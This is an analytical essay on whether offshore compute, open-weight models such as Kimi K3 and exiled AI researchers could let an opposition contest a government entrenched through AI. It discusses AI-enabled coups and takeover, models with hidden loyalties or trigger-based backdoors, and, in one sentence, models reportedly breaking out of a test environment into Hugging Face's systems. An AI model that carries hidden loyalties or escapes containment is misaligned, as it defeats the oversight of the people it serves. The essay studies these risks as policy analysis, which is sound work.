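# Offshore Compute, Model Weights and Exiled Talent as a Reserve Against AI-Enabled Entrenchment

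## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a government controls its country's leading AI developers and cancels the election that would have ended its time in office. The courts rule against it, and it ignores them. It uses automated surveillance to find protest organisers before the protests grow, and when officials resign, it uses software to do much of their work. The government has the best AI in the country, but some of the chips that run AI models are in data centres abroad, copies of some models are on foreign servers, and some of the researchers who know how to build such models have left the country or were already working elsewhere.

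Together these holdings form an *offshore reserve* of computing power, AI models and skilled people outside the government's jurisdiction. The question is whether an opposition could use them, one or ten years later, to contest the government's power. Governments in exile have supported themselves with gold and ships that an occupier could not reach. It is much less clear whether chips, models and engineers could serve the same purpose, partly because they lose value much faster than gold.

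### How AI could make a ruler's hold permanent

*Entrenchment* means that a ruler or group holds power that elections, revolt, coups or outside pressure can no longer take away. The *entrenched side* is that ruler or group, along with the AI developers and data centres it commands. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use a similar term, calling power structurally entrenched when it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They have in mind a majority of people losing their say, possibly worldwide, while the case above can occur in a single country.

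Entrenchment is better defined here as power that would be permanent without a reserve. The question is then whether the reserve changes that. If the definition is taken literally, so that nothing can undo an entrenched ruler's hold, it already rules out chips abroad undoing it.

The reason to expect AI to bring this about is that it could replace the people rulers have always needed. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to produce its income, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. A ruler has to earn and keep soldiers' loyalty, whereas a developer can train an AI system to obey one person. In one scenario the paper imagines, a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief,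 and nobody settles what they should do when those orders break the law. The robots need not replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the other forces stayed out of it.

After the coup, replacing people with AI also protects the ruler. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. The ruler can replace even the allies who helped him, which matters because generals and ministers have often removed leaders. Stead and Hobbs add two other ways regimes end that AI might prevent. Pressure from richer or better-armed rivals has brought down many governments, but a country whose AI lead reinforces itself may have no such rivals. AI systems built around a ruler's values could also keep enforcing those values after the ruler dies.

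Forethought describes two more routes to the same end. Someone inside an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty that pass every test and act on that loyalty later. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons at a level nobody else can match. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that a workforce of AI systems would spare such a group from having to persuade workers that its aim is good, or at least acceptable, as large projects have always had to do. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

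All this is argument from mechanism, as its proponents acknowledge. The 2025 report assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hadshar lists several ways the argument could fail: AI that improves AI might speed up progress only briefly, followers might catch up, and competition might keep strong models in many hands. If AI turns out too weak to replace soldiers and officials, the old checks survive and the opposition can rely on them. An offshore reserve is most needed where the government's AI is very strong, but there it would also face the strongest opponent.

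### Compute, weights and people

Physically, a current AI model is a very long list of numbers. In *training*, a developer runs text, images or practice problems through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, and they fit in a file. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a small model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has 32 billion weights, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many. At two bytes per weight, the small model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and the large one would need about six terabytes, or a few hard disks. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question, write a program or take the next step in a task.

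Both training and inference need *compute*, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that feeds them. It is the part of the reserve that a person cannot carry. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and a leading developer uses very many of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the largest system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, used about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use.

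Models also differ in who may hold their weights. Anyone may download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own service. The difference matters a great deal to an opposition abroad, because a government that controls the developer can have the opposition's account closed but cannot recall open weights that others have already copied.

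None of the three holdings is much use alone. Weights can't run without compute, and the largest need racks of costly chips to run at a useful speed. Compute is idle until someone installs a model, and it soon stops being useful without skilled people to keep the machines working, adapt the models to new tasks and train better ones. Skilled people can in principle rebuild the other two. Skill can also make a small budget go a long way. OLMo, for example, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and pruning. But those benchmarks don't cover all tasks, and researchers who want to train a model at the scale of Colossus still need billions of dollars and somebody willing to sell them chips.

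An opposition that lost its data centres might not be able to replace the chips quickly, even if it had the money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, and that new factories take years to build. The opposition would have to wait for chips behind the largest companies in the world.

A compute reserve also loses value over time, mostly because everyone else keeps buying. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent sales suggest a somewhat slower pace. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI puts the world's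 total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A reserve with 1% of that would have 171,000, not far from the size of Colossus in early 2025. If it bought nothing for two years and every chip still ran as well as before, its share would fall to about 0.16% at the slower rate and 0.09% at the faster one.

That share matters because compute increasingly substitutes for labour. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. The same reasoning applies to a government and its exiles. If their models are equally good, the side with a hundred times the compute can run about a hundred times as many AI workers.

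### Where the holdings are now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening, since the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same estimate in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI could work from customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips, about 18%, than of its compute, but many of its chips are weaker models, and American export controls keep the best ones from it.

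Other estimates differ. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives the United States 75% and China 15% as of May 2025, the same shares that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in a set of 500 large systems. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at nine to one. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, which is close to what Epoch AI's shares imply. The differences come partly from what each estimate counts, and they hardly affect the question of a reserve. The answer depends much more on which country the entrenched side governs. By Epoch AI's shares, if the ruler who cancels the election is in Beijing, about 90% of AI compute lies abroad. If he is in Washington, about 28% does, and more than a third of that is in China. The remaining 18% of the world's AI compute is spread across all other countries.

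Even that 18% overstates what would be out of Washington's reach, because American companies may own data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though that excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's compute. A country's companies may hold more positions in the AI supply chain than its territory hosts, or fewer. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions while Swiss territory hosts only one, and that Vietnam's companies hold one while its territory hosts four. They warn that neither kind of link proves that a government is in control. A government may have little hold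 over a foreign company's building on its territory, or over its own company's building abroad.

Current policy debate is mostly about the threat from foreign autocracies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, which is sound advice against that threat. But if the leading democracy itself stops being one, every data centre built there before then adds to what the entrenched side holds, and only those built in other democracies could help an opposition.

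Model copies are harder to map because copying a file leaves no customs record, and they need not stay near their makers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American hardware running models from China, so a reserve could take its weights from one country and its compute from another. People tend to go where the compute is. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented. According to Wang, Chinese researchers are drawn there by higher pay, much more compute and better colleagues. An entrenched American government would therefore start with most of the talent within its borders, and exiles would leave behind the compute that drew many of them there.

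### Six premises

The case for an offshore reserve rests on six claims:

1. When the entrenched side takes power, part of the world's compute, weights and talent lies outside its reach.
2. That part stays outside. The entrenched side cannot later seize it, disable it or frighten its people into silence.
3. Its holders can use it and renew it without the entrenched side's consent, even though the chips, software and spare parts may come from companies that the entrenched side commands.
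4. The opposition decides what the reserve does. The *host state*, the country on whose territory it stands, does not.
5. The reserve is capable enough for the task the opposition has in mind, which may fall well short of matching the government's best AI.
6. It remains capable enough while the entrenched side's lead grows.

The present distribution of compute is mainly evidence about the first claim, which it supports strongly for a Chinese government and weakly for an American one. It also raises a doubt about the third claim because, as Stanford HAI notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

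The case needs all six claims to hold, so moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence in the whole. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. But they are not independent, and one claim being true can make another more or less likely. A reserve that can buy new chips (the third claim) has a better chance of keeping up (the sixth). But a host state strong enough to protect the reserve from the entrenched side (the second) is also strong enough to tell the opposition what to do with it (the fourth). The whole argument also assumes that somewhere remains outside the entrenched side's control. That would no longer be true if a coup in the country with the leading AI eventually gave its leaders control over the rest of the world, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

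## What an opposition would need

How capable an offshore reserve must be depends on what the opposition wants to do with it, and "capable enough" can mean three different things.

*Parity* means roughly matching the government's AI, so if that gets much better, the opposition's must too. A *fixed threshold* is a level of capability that is enough however far ahead the government is. For example, a model that can translate a leaflet into a regional dialect can still do so after the government builds a better translator. *The means to rebuild* are what the opposition would need after the government had weakened or fallen for some other reason, such as a lost war or a fight over the succession. The quality of the government's AI would matter much less by then, and the main requirement would be that the reserve had survived.

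A task requires parity with the government's AI, rather than a fixed level of capability, if it would get harder when the government's AI improved. Such an improvement would make it harder to hide from the secret police but not to draft a tax form.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known fixed threshold is a small nuclear arsenal. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). America's thousands of extra warheads don't change this, as long as a few of North Korea's could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which size, strength and skill decide, and a crisis between nuclear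 powers to an auction, which the weaker side can win by accepting more risk.

Fearon expects this to outlast *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. To neutralise a small arsenal, the stronger state would have to destroy every weapon at once or stop every one the enemy launched. Either would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, against an enemy free to add decoys and hiding places. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some analysts who fear that AI could find hidden submarines or enable missile defences to stop every missile.

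*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models deterrence with a formula. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker loses D to retaliation, and the attempt uses up I either way. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth 102. At a 10% chance, the prize must be worth 910. A weak state can therefore make an attack unattractive by hiding a few weapons well, which lowers π. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, by contrast, the winner dominates the loser in every domain and the loser has nothing to retaliate with.

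That result depends on how much power AGI gives its owner. Fearon's argument is a good reason to doubt the result where the loser has nuclear weapons, but an exiled opposition has none. An old AI model also doesn't threaten anyone the way an old bomb does, because the harm it can do depends on the defences against it.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that North Korea's arsenal deters invasion, whereas the opposition wants to remove a government. Fearon notes that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule. An entrenched ruler would have the same advantage in an auction against the opposition's host. The nuclear case therefore supports a fixed threshold for defending a refuge abroad, but gives little reason to think one exists for removing the ruler.

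### What the reserve would be for

Much of the work of informing and organising people at home requires a fixed level of AI capability, however advanced the government's models are. Exiles can use a modest model to translate broadcasts, summarise a leaked budget or check a rumour against photographs. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar leaned towards measures of this kind as the most robust protection against concentrated power, because they help in many scenarios. They include fact-checking and forecasting tools for the public, and access to the best AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists. Hadshar expects events and AI-written text to come so fast that people will need AI to filter them, and the filter may be biased. An unbiased filter run from abroad would be useful even if the government had a more capable one.

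Persuasion and surveillance are contests, so if the government's AI can forge the exiles' messages or identify the people who read them, the exiles need better tools too. Fearon doubts that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and thinks it would more likely increase distrust and division. That would still hurt an opposition, which needs people to trust one another enough to act together.

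Protecting the opposition's own networks comes closer to requiring parity. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one, a point *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes about power grids and water systems. The paper adds that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better, and a small organisation of exiles could mostly use software of that kind. Some defences work however intelligent the opponent is. In one of Fearon's examples, no AI can predict a coin toss in a private room. A computer with no network connection is much harder to attack, so the exiles could keep archives and model weights on one, though they couldn't use it to talk to anyone at home.

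A host state would compare what the reserve adds to its economy and armed forces with what its rivals have. The standard here is therefore parity, though the host and its allies can meet it together. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, for much the same reason as Parrack. A host with nuclear weapons may be safe from invasion without the reserve. If the host has none, better AI might still favour it as the defender. Fearon guesses that AI will mostly improve firepower and targeting, which hurts attackers more because they have to cross open ground.

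A host might also settle for withstanding a stronger rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do roughly this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the AI race. For a host with a similar plan, a reserve would be spare capacity that keeps working after an attack. A small country would have far fewer resources to withstand an attack than the United States has.

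Examining the government's AI for hidden loyalties is the most demanding use. Forethought warns that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the audited company's. Auditors also need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full history of changes. Exiles would have little of this unless someone leaked it.

Detecting changes made to a model's weights after training is much easier. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and store copies in several safe places. Anyone who later gets access to the weights can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with a stored copy. A foreign archive could hold the fingerprint at almost no cost, but the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that the developer had put in during training.

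It is also unclear how much an audit would help once the ruler is in control, since by then the AI may obey him openly. An audit might still divide the ruling group, for instance if the exiles could show the head of state that his military AI secretly obeys the head of the company that built it. The best time for an audit may be after the government falls, when its successors inherit the AI, have full access to it, and need to know whom it obeys.

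The successors would also have to keep public services running, including paying pensions, scheduling hospital staff and keeping the electricity on. These tasks would be harder if the country had come to depend on AI, regardless of how capable the fallen government's AI was. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual entanglement in which people hand over so much to AI that they lose the skills to take it back. A country in that state might quickly need quite a capable replacement, so the means to rebuild should grow with its dependence on AI, but they don't have to keep pace with the most advanced systems. RAND, an American research organisation, makes the related point that firms and nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI may later pull ahead of their competitors if they are better at withstanding disruption and recovering from it.

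### Two years behind, with and without soldiers

If the government still needs human soldiers, a model two years behind the government's could help an exiled opposition change what those soldiers believe about one another. Mature democracies seldom have military coups, according to Forethought, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Coups often succeed when the plotters make success look inevitable. In both cases, much depends on what soldiers think other soldiers will do. The exiles could use their model to check reports that a garrison has refused orders, spread the news to other garrisons, and answer thousands of questions about pay, amnesty and the law.

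The government would use its newer AI to forge denials and search for the soldiers who replied, so the exiles would lose many of these exchanges. They don't need to win every one, but they do need enough soldiers in the right units to refuse at the same time. Better government models may make that harder to achieve, but they do not raise the number of soldiers needed.

If robots that obey the ruler replace the soldiers, exiles with the same model, chips and people can no longer stop the shooting by persuading anyone to put down a rifle. They could try to hack the robots, which Forethought treats as a route for someone with far stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else. They could support a foreign army, which would have to match the government's forces. Or they could keep the means to rebuild ready and wait for the government to fail for some other reason. The change of army alone turns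 a task with a nearly fixed threshold into one that requires parity with the government.

A few battalions of robots might be enough to keep the ruler in power, as they might be to carry out the coup. If so, human soldiers could not make a difference just by refusing to take part. The exiles would have to persuade them to fight the robots, which would be much harder than persuading them to refuse.

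How much a two-year gap matters also depends on the pace of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people, and point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. A reserve two years behind would then be missing what used to be twenty years of progress. It could still translate leaflets, but it would have little chance in any task that required parity.

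### Threatening to disable the government's AI

Breaking a machine often takes less skill than building one. An opposition that could not match the government's AI might therefore hope to deter the government by threatening to disable that AI. The capability needed to do so would be another kind of fixed threshold.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, contains the best-known proposal along these lines, though it is about rival states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The others would rather sabotage the project than wait. If every state knows this, none can expect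 to complete a bid for dominance, and all have a reason to hold back. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation between AI superpowers, because the biggest AI projects are hard to hide or defend. To make it safer, they want states to be clear about which projects they will not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

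Critics doubt that this would work even between states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps and nobody knows when to act. They add that the damaged project might recover, or the threat of war might deter the saboteur, noting that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that states will find it harder to watch one another's progress than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that rivals must be able to detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

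Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the scheme depends on stopping a project early, so it does not need the assured retaliation that nuclear deterrence requires. They propose fully automated AI research as a usable red line, since most projections put superintelligence months or years after it. They hope only to hold off a dangerous race for some years, which is a more modest claim than their critics suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect such an arrangement to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

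Even if the scheme works between states, an opposition without a state could hardly use it. The opposition would have no armed forces or intelligence service, so its host country would have to make the threat, and would do so for its own safety. If the ruler gave up any bid for dominance abroad and let inspectors in, the host would have what it wanted, and the ruler could go on governing at home. He might even be more secure than before, because foreign powers would have less reason to want him gone.

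Sabotage would also come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop a project before it produces a decisive lead over other states, but an entrenched ruler already has AI good enough to control his own country. Loosening his hold would mean disabling systems in daily use, some of which might also run hospitals. Retaliation would hurt the exiles more than the original attack hurt the government, which might have fifty data centres to their one. Even making the threat would give the government an excuse to attack the reserve and press the host to close it.

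The second part of *Superintelligence Strategy* would work directly against the reserve. It proposes that states keep advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by licensing sales of high-end chips and requiring chips that disable themselves after crossing a border without permission. A government may well call its peaceful opposition a terrorist group, and that same government may be the one issuing the licences. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Exiles would be among the groups shut out.

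The exiles might still be useful to a host that adopted the strategy. Some would know from experience how the government's laboratories work, and if states have trouble observing one another's progress, that knowledge could help the host more than the exiles' chips would.

### Spreading strong AI before anyone seizes power

Preventing a seizure of power would be better than reversing it, and one proposal is to spread advanced AI widely beforehand. Forethought argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had AI that was good at strategy, persuasion and hacking, because different groups could keep one another in check. Mark Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong,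 but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. On this view, the most dangerous thing AI companies could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the essay itself contains a serious objection to it. Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt. At a hundredfold gain, a system with 1% of the world's compute would slightly outweigh the other 99%. Giving everyone copies of last year's model would then do little to check whoever owned that system. Zuckerberg's answer calls for parity, with Meta and like-minded companies building enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

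The usual objection to such proposals is that spreading strong AI also arms people who want to do harm. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to help groups like the cult Aum Shinrikyo do far more damage than it did in 1995, when, with limited expertise, it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. They would spread a technology freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume warns that a model merely "good enough" to design a new pathogen will probably become accessible long before effective global safeguards exist. Because that threshold is also fixed,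 a terrorist group might do terrible things with an old model, just as an exile group might do useful work with one.

Spreading AI could also make war more likely. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that two sides may therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. A government might overestimate what exiles and their hosts were doing in a foreign data centre and attack it out of fear.

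There are good arguments both for sharing AI capabilities widely and for restricting them, and the best answer so far is to set different rules for each capability. Forethought would share strategic planning abilities widely or, where that is too dangerous, at least with all political parties and foreign governments. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and keep weapons research under the oversight of several government bodies. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also favours sharing capabilities broadly but warns that the risks need careful weighing.

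Forethought's division between uses with a fixed threshold and uses that need parity suits an offshore reserve fairly well. The fixed-threshold uses, such as informing people and running public services, mostly need the abilities that are safest to share. Hacking and weapons design are the most dangerous to share, and a reserve would need parity in them to be much use anyway. However, one general-purpose model may have all these abilities. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo that, so anyone who puts weights in a reserve has to trust the people who will hold them.

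## Open-weight models as a reserve of copies

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

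Six weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, and anyone with enough disk space could download them. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch K3 off in the same way, because the people who run it have their own copies of the weights. Open-weight models are therefore the one part of an offshore reserve that already exists without anyone planning it.

### Why nobody can recall the file

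A government that wanted to get rid of K3 would have to delete every copy, because the opposition needs only one surviving copy. Moonshot could not delete the copies on other people's disks. Microsoft's open letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

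Suppose there are *n* copies, and the government has the same chance *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is *p*ⁿ. Even if *p* is 90%, the government has only a 35% chance of destroying all of ten copies. With fifty copies the chance is about 0.5%, and with a hundred it is about 0.003%.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that copies are lost independently. Let *c* be the chance of a single event that makes every copy useless at once. The chance of losing the model is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ, which cannot fall below *c*. If *c* is 5%, the chance of loss is 5.5% with fifty copies and 5% with a million. Beyond a few dozen copies, an opposition gains more by varying where and how copies are kept than by making more of them.

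Many copies of an open model can depend on the same host. Many people use K3 through a company that runs it for them and have never stored a copy themselves. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that one service already offered the model from seven such providers. Many others rely on Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main public repository of open models. Developers offering a compressed version of K3 ask for donations on their Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, because storage on the site is becoming their main bottleneck. The site is also vulnerable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. If the site went down for good, the copies on private disks would survive, but there might be fewer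 of those than the download figures suggest.

Copies can also share a legal system. A single legislature could outlaw all fifty disks held in one country, and a treaty could outlaw copies in many countries at once.

Copies that depend on the same hardware share another risk, because losing that hardware leaves the files intact but unusable. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running large models, list chips for K3 from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies. But vLLM's *Kimi K3* page also links to a version for chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, stored on a Chinese site called ModelScope. That copy has a different host, falls under different law and runs on different hardware, so it adds more security than another download from Hugging Face would. When K3 came out, vLLM could run it only through a ready-made package that included several unfinished software components. An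 archive that saved only the weights might have no way to run them in five years, so it should also keep the program, the drivers and ideally a working machine.

A ruler can download the same weights, but this hardly matters if his government already has better AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar point in a July statement for the company, saying that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. But a dictator with no AI industry could use K3 to read his citizens' messages, so open weights may help create some of the regimes the reserve is meant to oppose. When both sides have the same model, the side with more chips can run more of it, so open weights help the opposition most with tasks that require only a fixed level of capability.

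### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The space they need depends on how many bits are used to store each one. Running the model requires chips with enough memory to hold them all. Nvidia's B300, a current high-end AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to the server maker Supermicro (2026), and servers usually contain eight of these chips.

| Bits per weight | Storage | B300 chips to hold the weights | Eight-chip servers |
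|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 20 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 5 | 1 |

Moonshot released K3 at roughly 4-bit precision. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, the company adapted the model to that precision during the later stages of training, so the compact file is the finished model rather than a degraded copy of a larger one. The download is 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than the table gives, probably because some parts of the model still use 16 bits, as NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* instructions indicate.

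K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Most of its layers contain 896 sub-networks, called experts, and use 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The chips must also hold the text being processed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a single server with eight B300s, and that it needs at least 16 B200s, a related chip with less memory. The American dealer Exxact sells an eight-chip B300 server from $414,755. Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* listing prices Nvidia's own version, with three years of support, at about £540,000 and gives no delivery date.

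Renting is quicker but soon costs more. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for about $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price eight chips cost $87 an hour, or about $760,000 a year. Buying the Exxact server would be cheaper after less than seven months, excluding electricity and staff. Exiles could also run K3 on older equipment. In July the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, which are not on the official list, at $64 an hour.

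One server would be enough for a newsroom or a research group. Exiles would need many servers to serve millions of people in their home country, and vLLM's developers recommend more than one for any heavy traffic. Storing a model costs almost nothing because the whole file fits on a portable drive. An opposition could therefore keep dozens of copies in different countries and pay for only one or two machines to run them.

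### What the maker may have hidden

A developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a trigger, such as a date, a phrase or a certain kind of user, and then do something harmful, such as putting a security hole into a program it writes or leaving a name out of a summary. Testers can find such behaviour if they happen to try the trigger, but they cannot try every possible input. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Chinese open-weight models might contain back doors and that audits gave only limited assurance. The letter also warned that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American.

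Hidden behaviour is another cause of failure that all the copies in a reserve share, because copying a model with a back door also copies the back door.

The danger depends on which country the ruler governs. If he governs China, exiles who use K3 are relying on a company that he can command, and requests that criticise him would be an obvious trigger. If he governs the United States, a Chinese developer has little reason to help him, although it might have built in something for Beijing. So American exiles might be safer with a Chinese model, and Chinese exiles with an American one. Better still, an opposition could keep models from several countries and have them check each other's work.

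Even models from different countries may not be fully independent. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model could pick up some of the stronger one's faults. American officials accuse Moonshot of making K3 partly this way. China's Ministry of Commerce denies it, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records.

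Open weights do have some advantages here. The file never changes after its release, so the maker cannot add a back door later, and once one tester finds a fault, every user can check for it. Exiles can also run the model on a machine with no network connection, where it cannot send their secrets to anyone, though it could still write bad code. The ordinary software that comes with it needs more care. Following vLLM's instructions for K3 makes the user's machine accept code supplied with the weights, but a programmer can at least read that code, while nobody can yet reliably read the weights.

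The signatories of the July letter Microsoft published go further and argue that openness makes AI safer because many researchers can examine the models. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. His doubt seems justified for hidden triggers, because many testers who lack a good method may all miss the same trigger. An opposition would be wise to use K3 for work that people can check and to keep it away from decisions that could get someone arrested.

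### What a ban could reach

A ban on open-weight models could target publication, hosting, use or future releases, and each would affect a reserve differently.

A ban on publishing the weights of an existing model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

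A ban on hosting would stop companies from storing the file for others or running it as a service. This would sharply reduce the number of users, because few people own a server that can run K3. A ban on use would forbid organisations from running the model at all. A government can enforce that against its own suppliers and large companies, but hardly against someone with a private machine. Tom's Hardware suggested in July that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible. Neither kind of ban would apply to a server abroad unless an American company owned it or the host country adopted the same rule.

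A ban on future releases would not affect existing copies, but it would do a reserve the most harm in the long run. It is also the easiest ban to enforce, because the government only has to give orders to a few developers and doesn't have to search for copies.

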